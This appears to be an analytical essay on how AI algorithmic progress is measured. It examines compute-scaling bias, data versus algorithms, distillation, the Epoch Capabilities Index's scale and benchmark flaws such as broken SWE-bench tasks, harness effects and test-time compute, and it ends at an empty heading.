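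Cunningham and colleagues consider the neutral model conclusively refuted by the scaling experiments, but experiments at this scale can't support so strong a conclusion. They also offer another reading of the evidence, in which developers found methods that favour large training runs because they were planning such runs. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. On this reading, the past bias is real but partly reflects developers' choices, so Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats it as only weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress forward.

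Bias also makes the measured rate depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same modern methods, one of which doubles training efficiency at every size. The series' efficiency grows 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

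Even for a fixed pair of methods, the compute that the new one saves in matching the old one can differ from the extra compute that the old one would need to match the new one. Anson Ho asks whether the two are equal in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, and they differ on the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. A Transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP using about 7 times less compute, but an LSTM would need about 15 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP.

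Estimates from published models can hide all this. Ho and colleagues (2024) tried equations in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time. These explained between 88 and 91 per cent of the variation in held-out results, compared with about 91 per cent for the equation they chose, so the data could barely distinguish neutral from biased progress. Ho and colleagues (2025) had too few starting models of different sizes to examine the question.

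Results in image recognition hint that some methods help more at larger scales. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 5.4 months for 84 per cent and every 0.7 months for 88 per cent. But only the newest models reached the highest accuracy, so the 0.7-month figure comes from a short record, which can easily give an extreme rate.

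### Better data

The word "algorithmic" can be misleading because algorithmic efficiency also counts gains from better training text. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should split the gain into algorithms and data, and that data would get the larger part. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says it performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although their design and training setup are practically identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions similar to the tasks used to test models.

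Developers also spend heavily on data. Millidge notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. Some of that money pays doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

When a productivity measure counts compute as the only input, the residual includes gains from both a better filter for web pages and a million answers written by paid experts. The filter is an invention that others can copy cheaply, but the answers are an input, like compute, and next year's model may need a million more. Statisticians who study the wider economy would try to count the answers as a larger or better input, much as they count an educated workforce as more labour.

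Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han did almost exactly this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them from scratch with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, instead of on loss.

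At the largest budget, moving from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large as the gain from the recipe. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about 65 per cent of the combined gain.

The product of the two savings is 44, but when Patel and Han changed data and recipe together, they found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. They call the two effects mostly independent because adding them explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. That may be true of scores, but multiplying the separate compute savings would overstate the total threefold.

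The split might be different in a large model. Small models benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while many improvements to model design keep very large training runs from failing and don't reduce the compute a small run needs. Both effects would make the experiment overstate the importance of data at the frontier. On the other hand, the text collections came mostly from the same web archive, so the experiment leaves out expert-written and artificial data, the kinds Millidge stresses most. Choosing other tests would also change the result. In a large comparison of text collections that Gundlach and colleagues cite, run at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, most common web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other, although its creators claimed a factor of 10 for their own collection.

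Ho accepts that better data may account for most of the measured progress, but he is not sure the numbers support this. His 2024 study with colleagues attributed most of the gain to more efficient use of data, which fits Millidge's view, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. He finds data a more convincing explanation than scale for why capabilities kept improving over the year to early 2026, when training compute did not grow much. The two explanations can also overlap, since better data may help more in larger training runs.

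### Compute spent on other models

Distillation gives a small model the benefit of a larger model's training, but analysts usually count only the small model's compute. Ho's overview gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance and used 3 per cent of the compute, which, taken at face value, is a 33-fold gain in efficiency.

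But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. If BERT's training compute is 100 units, producing DistilBERT from scratch took 103, slightly more than training BERT alone. If ten such small models share BERT as their teacher, each accounts for 10 units of BERT's compute plus 3 of its own, and the gain is 7.7-fold, ignoring the small loss in performance.

The right figure depends on the question. For a company that can already use the large model, the additional compute is 3 units, so 33-fold describes how much less compute it needs to catch up. But 33-fold far overstates how much better the whole industry has become at turning compute into capability. The large model is a produced input, like steel in a car factory, and an industry-wide measure has to include the compute used to produce it. Training text written by the large model raises the same problem, and generating that text takes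 further compute.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, warns against being reassured by estimates that happen to agree. He lists three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first two are for the compute needed to train a model, but the third is for the compute needed to run one, which he thinks has fallen mainly because of distillation.

Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the measured progress. Some of the studies in Ho's overview tried to exclude distilled models and artificial data and still found very fast progress. Distillation should also distort the measure less for the leading models, which have no better model to learn from, although Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't correct for this distortion without knowing which models were distilled.

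### Differences between laboratories

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate can be wrong because it assumes that every laboratory's methods are equally good. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after learning from small experiments how good their methods are, so the quality of the methods influences the size of the training run.

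This distortion can make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the fitted equation attributes some of the benefit of their methods to data, and the estimate is too low. But a developer with excellent methods may lead with a modest dataset while a weaker rival compensates with more data. Data then look less useful than they are, and the estimate is too high. A critic of MIRI's estimate described Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B as cases of this second kind.

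Whitfill illustrates the size of the problem with simulations that use the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. In the simulations, the true growth rate of data efficiency was 45 per cent a year. The standard approach estimated 16.5 per cent when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

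His best-known figure, that progress may be overstated by a factor of nine, comes from a separate comparison. In the equation, the growth rate of data efficiency is one fitted number divided by another. The numerator represents how quickly loss falls from year to year. The denominator is the exponent on data, which represents how quickly loss falls as the dataset grows. Ho and colleagues' fit gave an exponent of about 0.04, but experiments with fixed methods put it at about 0.37. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 and keeping the numerator the same makes the growth rate about nine times smaller.

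The factor of nine applies to the growth rate of data efficiency, not to the yearly multiple. Whitfill's simulated growth rate of 0.45 was roughly half of what Ho and colleagues had found, so theirs was about 0.9, or a 2.5-fold gain each year. A ninth of that rate is 0.1, or a gain of about 10 per cent a year. Whitfill says the same reasoning holds for the efficient use of parameters, but he calculates no factor for it. Ho extends the figure to software progress as a whole when he writes that growth rates might be as much as nine times slower.

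Whitfill calls the factor "very much a first-pass argument", since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill's formulas also suggest that differences between laboratories can't be the whole explanation. For those differences alone to reduce an exponent of 0.37 to 0.04, developers with ten times as much data as others in the same year would have to be, on average, nearly eight times worse at using it. That may be true of a few companies, but it is hard to believe of the field as a whole. The factor of one ninth is better treated as an extreme case than as a correction to the published rate.

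The later estimates based on model families avoid part of the problem, but they assume that compute has the same effect with everyone else's methods, which is doubtful if some designs scale better than others. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this, as did Patel and Han, but their largest runs used about 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, respectively. Even 10^19 is 20,000 times less than the 2 × 10^23 that Gundlach and colleagues take as the frontier, and at that scale a change such as the Chinchilla rule saves almost no compute.

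## Turning benchmark scores into a quantity of output

To measure productivity, an analyst needs a number for output as well as a proper count of the inputs. Ratios between output numbers must be meaningful, because productivity growth is calculated from them. Tonnes of wheat work because two tonnes are twice as much wheat as one. AI researchers mostly have benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and a model's score is usually the percentage it answers correctly.

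A percentage score on a benchmark is a poor measure of the quantity of output. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scores 78 per cent on mock papers for an American school mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems. Neither figure is an amount of mathematical ability. A model that scored 38 per cent on FrontierMath would solve twice as many of its problems as GPT-5 mini, but that would not show that it was twice as good at mathematics.

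### Scales, floors and ceilings

Statisticians distinguish scales by the comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as in a league table, where the gap between first and second place may be large or tiny. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as warming from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a rise from 283 to 293, or 3.5 per cent.

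A productivity measure requires output on a ratio scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can usually only rank models. A percentage score measures how many answers were right on a ratio scale, but as a measure of the ability behind those answers, it shows which model is better but not by how much.

The trouble is easiest to see near the ends of the scale. A model that scores zero may still have some ability, and one that scores 100 per cent may have far more than the test can show. Multiple-choice tests with four options have a floor of about 25 per cent, which a model can reach by guessing. Near the top, each further percentage point tends to be harder to gain, quite apart from benchmarks whose answer keys contain mistakes. Compare a rise from 50 to 60 per cent with one from 90 to 95:

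| Score | Gain in points | Wrong answers | Odds of a right answer | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | fall by a fifth | 1 to 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | fall by half | 9 to 19 | 0.75 |

The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rise from 50% to 60% is twice as large in percentage points as a rise from 90% to 95%, but the second rise is nearly twice as large in log-odds. Log-odds have no upper limit, so measured progress doesn't have to slow down as a model approaches a perfect score.

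Odds measure success on a particular test, so they don't provide the ratio scale that productivity needs, even though they have a true zero. Lewis gives the example of two people who get 6 and 4 out of 10 in mathematics. The first has 2.25 times the odds of the second ((6/4) ÷ (4/6)), but it would be silly to call that person 2.25 times as good at mathematics. An easier or harder set of questions could give a different ratio for the same two people.

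### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single test also can't show a long trend. Epoch AI finds that models tend to reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses the method from Ho et al. (2025), which adapts item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

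The method assumes that three numbers determine a model's score on a benchmark:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α the benchmark's slope. The same equation is simpler in log-odds:

log-odds of the score = α × (C − D)

When capability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero and the model scores 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index:

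| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML (e^0.8) and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI (e^2.1), so reading the gain as a ratio of odds requires choosing a benchmark first.

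Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. Model P has taken only the easy test, model R only the hard one, and model Q both.

1. P scores 50 per cent on the easy test, so its capability is 0.
2. Q scores 88 per cent on the easy test. The log-odds of 88 per cent are about 2, so its capability is 2.
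3. Q scores 27 per cent on the hard test. The log-odds are about −1, so the hard test is one unit above Q, at 3.
4. R scores 50 per cent on the hard test, so its capability is also 3.

R is therefore three units more capable than P, and the equation predicts that R would score about 95 per cent on the easy test.

Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, and scores are noisy, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet, so most results lie on the flat lower end of the curve. The researchers suspect that the method overestimates how difficult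 these benchmarks are.

Epoch AI now fits the same equation with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model as well as a central one. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not training compute or release dates, so an analyst can later study how capability grew with compute or over time without having assumed a relationship.

### The arbitrary zero

The equation uses C and D only through their difference, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Researchers therefore have to choose the scale's zero point and the size of its units, because the data can't determine them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet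 at 130 and that of GPT-5 at 150.

These choices greatly affect any percentage change in score. On the scale in the paper, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a rise of 66 per cent. On Epoch AI's scale, the same two models score about 126 and 150, a rise of 19 per cent.

The same problem affects longer comparisons. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI of 125.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, has one of 161.3, which is 28 per cent higher. Subtract 100 from every score, which Epoch AI could do tomorrow without losing any information, and the rise is from 25.8 to 61.3, or 138 per cent. (In Epoch AI's September 2026 edition the scores are 126.2 and 161.7. Scores shift slightly whenever new results come in, but the gap between these two models has stayed at 35.5 points.)

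If the index served as output in a productivity measure, whether productivity rose or fell could depend on where the scale's zero is set. If a company doubled its research staff between two models with these scores, index points per researcher would fall by 36 per cent on the published scale but rise by 19 per cent on the shifted one. Dividing a model's price by its ECI has the same problem.

Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that the index's absolute values mean nothing by themselves and that the index is meant for comparing differences. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Shifting the scale changes neither rate, and stretching it multiplies both by the same factor, so the finding that progress nearly doubled in speed holds in either case.

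A growth rate for output doesn't survive in this way. Take a gain of 15 points from a starting score of 150:

- Measured by the index itself, output grows by 10 per cent.
- Measured by time horizon, it grows about eightfold. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete.
- Measured by e^ECI, the definition of capability in Cunningham and colleagues, it grows 3.3 million-fold.

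No experiment could show that one of these is the true growth of capability. Cunningham and colleagues note that the elasticity of capability with respect to compute depends on how one defines capability.

### Are the intervals real?

Comparing differences in scores makes sense only if a point means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI intends its scale to work this way, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the equal intervals come from the equation's S-shaped curve, not from the data. IQ scores have the same weakness, because test designers fit results to a bell curve, which fixes the spacing between scores in advance.

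Ho and colleagues tried replacing the curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. The line explained 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4 per cent for the curve, and the two predicted held-out results about equally well. But they give different relative sizes for the rises in the earlier table. On a single benchmark, a rise from 90 to 95 per cent is larger than a rise from 50 to 60 under the curve, but half as large under the straight line.

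The disagreement matters less when there are many benchmarks, because each model will score in the middle range on some of them, where the curve is nearly straight. Lewis accepts that a different curve would mostly change small gaps between neighbouring models and have little effect on the broad trend. He also notes that the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks would look much the same. A smooth upward trend on the chart is therefore weak evidence that the intervals are equal.

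His more serious objection concerns new benchmarks. If AI progress were slowing while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models would still pass through the benchmarks at a steady rate. The method can detect the narrowing through the slopes, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its position and steepness. Without this assumption, one can infer little more from the data than the order of the models.

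Ho and colleagues checked how much the choice of benchmarks matters. In 100 trials, they removed a random part of the collection and recalculated the yearly gain of the best models. The median gain was 0.54 units, almost the same as the 0.55 they found with all the benchmarks, and 95 per cent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So the rate doesn't depend on a few unusual tests. But every trial used the same curve, and removing some benchmarks wouldn't correct a fault that most of them share.

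### Capability in units of compute

The usual solution is to convert a gain in capability into the growth in training compute that would have produced it with unchanged methods. Compute, unlike capability, has a ratio scale, so 2 × 10^25 FLOP is twice as much as 10^25 FLOP.

The conversion requires an estimate of how many points correspond to a given increase in compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this by regressing the ECI on the logarithm of training compute across many models. They find that the index rises by about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. A doubling of compute then corresponds to 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase to 15.

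The rest is arithmetic from their slope and not a result that they published:

1. The best models gain about 15 points a year.
2. Dividing by the slope gives 15 ÷ 6.5 = 2.3 e-folds.
3. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^2.3, or about 10, each year.
4. Training compute itself has grown 4 to 5 times a year.
5. Algorithms account for the remaining factor, which is 10 ÷ 5 to 10 ÷ 4, or 2 to 2.5 times a year.

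The result doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary zero point or unit. Subtracting 100 from every score changes neither the yearly gain nor the slope, and doubling every score doubles both, so step 2 gives the same answer in either case. In principle, the conversion doesn't need equal intervals either. An analyst who could train models with last year's methods at every budget could find the budget at which one of them matched this year's model, and an ordinal scale is enough to identify a match. Nobody can afford that experiment, so analysts use a straight line with a single slope, which does assume equal intervals.

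The resulting algorithmic factor is lower than most published estimates of algorithmic progress, and it is sensitive to every number in the calculation. Epoch AI's September 2026 edition gives a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, which would reduce the factor to between 1.7 and 2.2. The figure for growth in training compute comes from a 2010 to 2024 trend, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on later models are scarce. Anson Ho's overview for Epoch AI suggests that training compute grew little in the year to early 2026. If training compute only doubled in a year when the index rose by 15 points, the same calculation would give an algorithmic factor of 5.

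### The biased exchange rate

The slope is the least reliable of these numbers. It comes from a regression across models from different years, so, like Ho and colleagues' estimate from all models together, it probably includes some gains that came from better methods rather than more compute.

Suppose that the true slope is 4 points per e-fold. Each year, developers increase training compute by 1.5 e-folds (a factor of 4.5) and improve their algorithms by 1 e-fold (a factor of 2.7), so capability rises by 4 × 2.5 = 10 points. An analyst plots the capability of one leading model per year against its training compute. The line rises by 10 points for every 1.5 e-folds, a slope of 6.7. Dividing the yearly gain of 10 points by this slope gives 1.5 e-folds, which equals the growth in compute, so the analyst estimates zero algorithmic progress.

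This is an extreme case because the analyst used only one model per year. Real datasets also include small and large models from the same year. Comparing these shows the effect of compute when methods are similar, which brings the estimated slope closer to its true value. Some of the bias is still likely to remain unless the regression also controls for differences in methods. Errors in the compute estimates can have the opposite effect and flatten the line.

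Ho and colleagues' results suggest how large the bias might be. On their scale, the slope was 0.22 for all models together, about 30 per cent higher than the average of 0.168 within model families. If 6.5 is too high in the same proportion, the true slope is about 5 points.

The scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 edition allow a more direct check with two of Meta's model families. All sizes within a family use the same data, so ten times the parameters means about ten times the compute. Llama 2 rises from 98.4 points with 7 billion parameters to 113.6 with 70 billion, which is 6.6 points per e-fold. Llama 3.1 rises from 115.4 points with 8 billion to 129.0 with 405 billion, which is only 3.5 points per e-fold.

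| Source of the slope | Points per e-fold | Yearly growth in effective compute | Left for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models (Cunningham and colleagues) | 6.5 | 10 times | 2 to 2.5 times |
| The same, reduced for bias | 5 | 20 times | 4 to 5 times |
| Llama 2 | 6.6 | 10 times | 2 to 2.4 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.5 | 73 times | 15 to 18 times |

All four rows assume a yearly gain of 15 points and 4- to 5-fold growth in training compute. The second row is the most reasonable central estimate, and it is close to the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues published. But its correction comes from an earlier version of the index, and the two families differ on whether 6.5 is too high. Each family's slope also depends on just two scores. The 90 per cent interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model runs from 104 to 121 points, and that uncertainty alone would allow any slope between about 1.9 and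 6.3.

### Output measured in units of an input

Converting capability into compute leaves output without a unit of its own. It is like measuring a harvest by the number of hectares needed to grow it with old seed. If new seed lets a farm grow on 10 hectares what used to take 20, the measure correctly shows that land productivity has doubled, but it doesn't show how much wheat there is or whether anyone wants it.

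With a slope of 6.5, the 35.5 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro are equivalent to about 235 times as much training compute, but few people would say that GPT-5.5 Pro is 235 times as useful. Every point counts as 17 per cent more compute, whether it makes a model newly useful in some profession or only improves its answers to puzzles. If each further gain in capability requires a larger multiple of compute than the last, output in compute units will grow rapidly even if users notice the same modest improvement each year.

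The exchange rate, and therefore the unit of output, also depends on which old methods the analyst imagines scaling up. With the slope from Llama 3.1, the same 35.5 points are equivalent to about 25,000 times as much compute, because those methods gain less from extra compute. If the gain in score is large enough, the old methods might not reach it with any amount of compute.

Finally, a score depends on more than training compute. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark results often also depend on how much compute a model uses while answering. A company can therefore raise a model's ECI without changing the training run by letting the model use more compute per answer. The conversion expresses this gain as extra training compute too, but since actual training compute hasn't changed, the gain appears in the residual as better algorithms.

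## Whether a higher score means a better model

An index such as the ECI can put scores on a more even scale, but it does not correct errors in them. If a model passes a test because it has already seen the answers, or fails because the answer key is wrong, the index includes that error. A gain caused by a change in the test then counts as algorithmic progress.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

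SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes tests that the model can't see. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

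OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required something not mentioned in the bug report. In one case the tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that uses any other name fails.

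The models had also memorised parts of the benchmark. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

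Faulty tests hide progress, whereas memorised answers create the appearance of it. The 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks comes to 82, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. Suppose that a model can pass these 82 only by remembering the original fix, and that the other 418 tasks are sound. The same six-point rise then has very different meanings:

| Assumption | Success rate on sound tasks | Gain in log-odds |
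|---|---|---|
| All 500 tasks are sound | 74.9% to 80.9% | 0.35 |
| 82 tasks are impossible and models remember nothing | 89.6% to 96.8% | 1.25 |
| 82 tasks are impossible and the last six points are remembered fixes | 89.6%, unchanged | 0 |

The last row is plausible, since the 31 tasks make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, slightly more than the whole rise. Choosing between the rows would require knowing how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had already solved. The audit also covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find faults that lower scores and to miss tests so lax that wrong fixes pass.

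OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

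A model that solved only sound tasks could not reach that score. It could score at most 72.6 per cent if 200 tasks are broken, and 65.9 per cent if 249 are. The leading model must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8 to 14 per cent of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be good solutions that happened to match an unstated requirement. But for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that lax tests accept incomplete fixes, so some of the passes are probably undeserved.

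In mathematics, benchmark errors mostly lowered scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a 12 June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the FrontierMath problems. The website systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcement, scores rose across the board and the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

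The faulty first version was good enough for ranking models, but not for measuring how far apart they were. Charting old models' scores from that version alongside new models' scores from the second would make the correction look like progress. Epoch AI retested some older models on the second version, so their scores can be compared consistently with those of newer models.

### The software around the model

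In many tests a model works through a harness, a program that presents the task, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. The harness can affect a score as much as a new generation of models does. ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores well by finishing them in few moves compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same OpenAI model on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

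ARC Prize obtained the lower score with its Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It obtained the higher score with its Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the history when it gets long. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the lower-scoring one.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score rose to 38.3 per cent and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest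 in this result because it sells access to its models through an interface with these settings, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the finding.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. TNW had made the same comparison itself. The change of harness accounts for about 37 of the 92 points between the two scores. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large.

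Keeping the harness fixed is the obvious solution for measuring progress over time, but it can put newer models at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes it tests them under conditions that ChatGPT users don't face. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Standard score is safer for measuring training efficiency, because a developer can improve how a model's history is stored without retraining the model. This improves the software but does not reduce the compute needed for training.

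The harness can also change while the benchmark's name stays the same. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its test software in February 2026, so part of any rise in scores from before that date to after it may come from the upgrade.

### Compute spent on answering

A model uses computation for each small piece of text it produces, so it uses more when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Writing out the reasoning can help it break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try a different approach. A developer can also let the model make several attempts and choose the best. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 per cent. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the score more than doubles without further training.

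In ARC Prize's results for Astra, the score varied widely with the amount of reasoning. With the Standard harness, the same trained model scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort, 38.6 at medium, 54.8 at high and 62.7 at the maximum. But the effort setting is a poor guide to the total compute used. The run at maximum effort cost the least, perhaps because more reasoning about each move meant fewer wasted moves. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2 per cent, twice its score at low effort. With the Provider Adapter harness, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting.

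Cunningham and colleagues give figures that can be used to estimate roughly how much extra answering compute could distort a measure of algorithmic progress. From an older study of the trade-off between training and answering compute, they infer a parameter that implies one ECI point is worth about 16 to 35 per cent more answering compute. Ten times as much answering compute would then be worth 8 to 15 points.

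With Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 points per e-fold, the usual calculation would count those points as a 3- to 11-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. They warn that the slope is out of date and combines estimates from different tasks and model generations, so these figures indicate only how large the error might be.

Some of the gain from longer reasoning comes from better methods. Developers had to find ways to train models to reason usefully at length, and an older model would probably benefit less from the same extra compute. An analyst could separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute by comparing models that use the same amount of compute to answer, or by treating that compute as a second input.

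### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on problems that resemble the test questions but aren't taken from the test. Qwen3's training data, for example, includes exam-style questions. Such training makes a model better at answering exam questions, but the improvement may not carry over to other work.

In an overview for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepts that this makes measured progress look faster than it is, but "not by that much", because models generalise to some extent. He says he can't be more precise. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, two researchers who forecast AI development, had lowered their estimates of algorithmic progress partly for this reason.

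Ho's argument is more plausible for growth rates than for levels. If training for the test added 5 ECI points to every model, old and new, the yearly gain would not change. Such training inflates the growth rate only if it increases over time, but even a small increase can matter. Suppose it contributes 2 of the 15 points the best models gain in a year. At 5 points per e-fold, the slope corrected for bias in the previous section, the other 13 points correspond to a 13-fold rise in effective compute, compared with 20-fold for all 15. The part left for algorithms falls from 4–5 times a year to about 3 times. This correction is moderate compared with Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times, mainly because that interval is so wide.

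### Narrow and broad capabilities

Whether training for the test counts as a distortion also depends on which output one wants to measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect economic output. If a model improves only at programming, that improvement is what matters to someone asking whether AI can speed up its own development, but the higher score could badly mislead someone asking about wages or national income.

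The same algorithmic improvements can raise narrow and broad capability at different rates. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles narrow capability, but the first doubling raises broad capability by 40 per cent, the second by 20 per cent and the third by 10 per cent. After three doublings, narrow capability has grown eightfold and broad capability only 1.85-fold. An analyst could therefore calculate fast or slow progress from the same improvements, depending on which capability the benchmark measured.

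Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, mainly in fields where a computer can easily check the result, such as software, games and mathematics. Benchmark designers favour these fields for the same reason. SWE-bench uses automated tests, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals. An index built from such benchmarks therefore probably tracks narrow capabilities more closely than broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that dividing capabilities into narrow and broad is a simplification, and progress in programming could eventually lead to methods that help everywhere.

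One suggestion is that broad capability could in practice be defined by its economic value. This would give output a meaningful unit, but it would require measuring what people achieve with each model.

### Time saved on professional tasks

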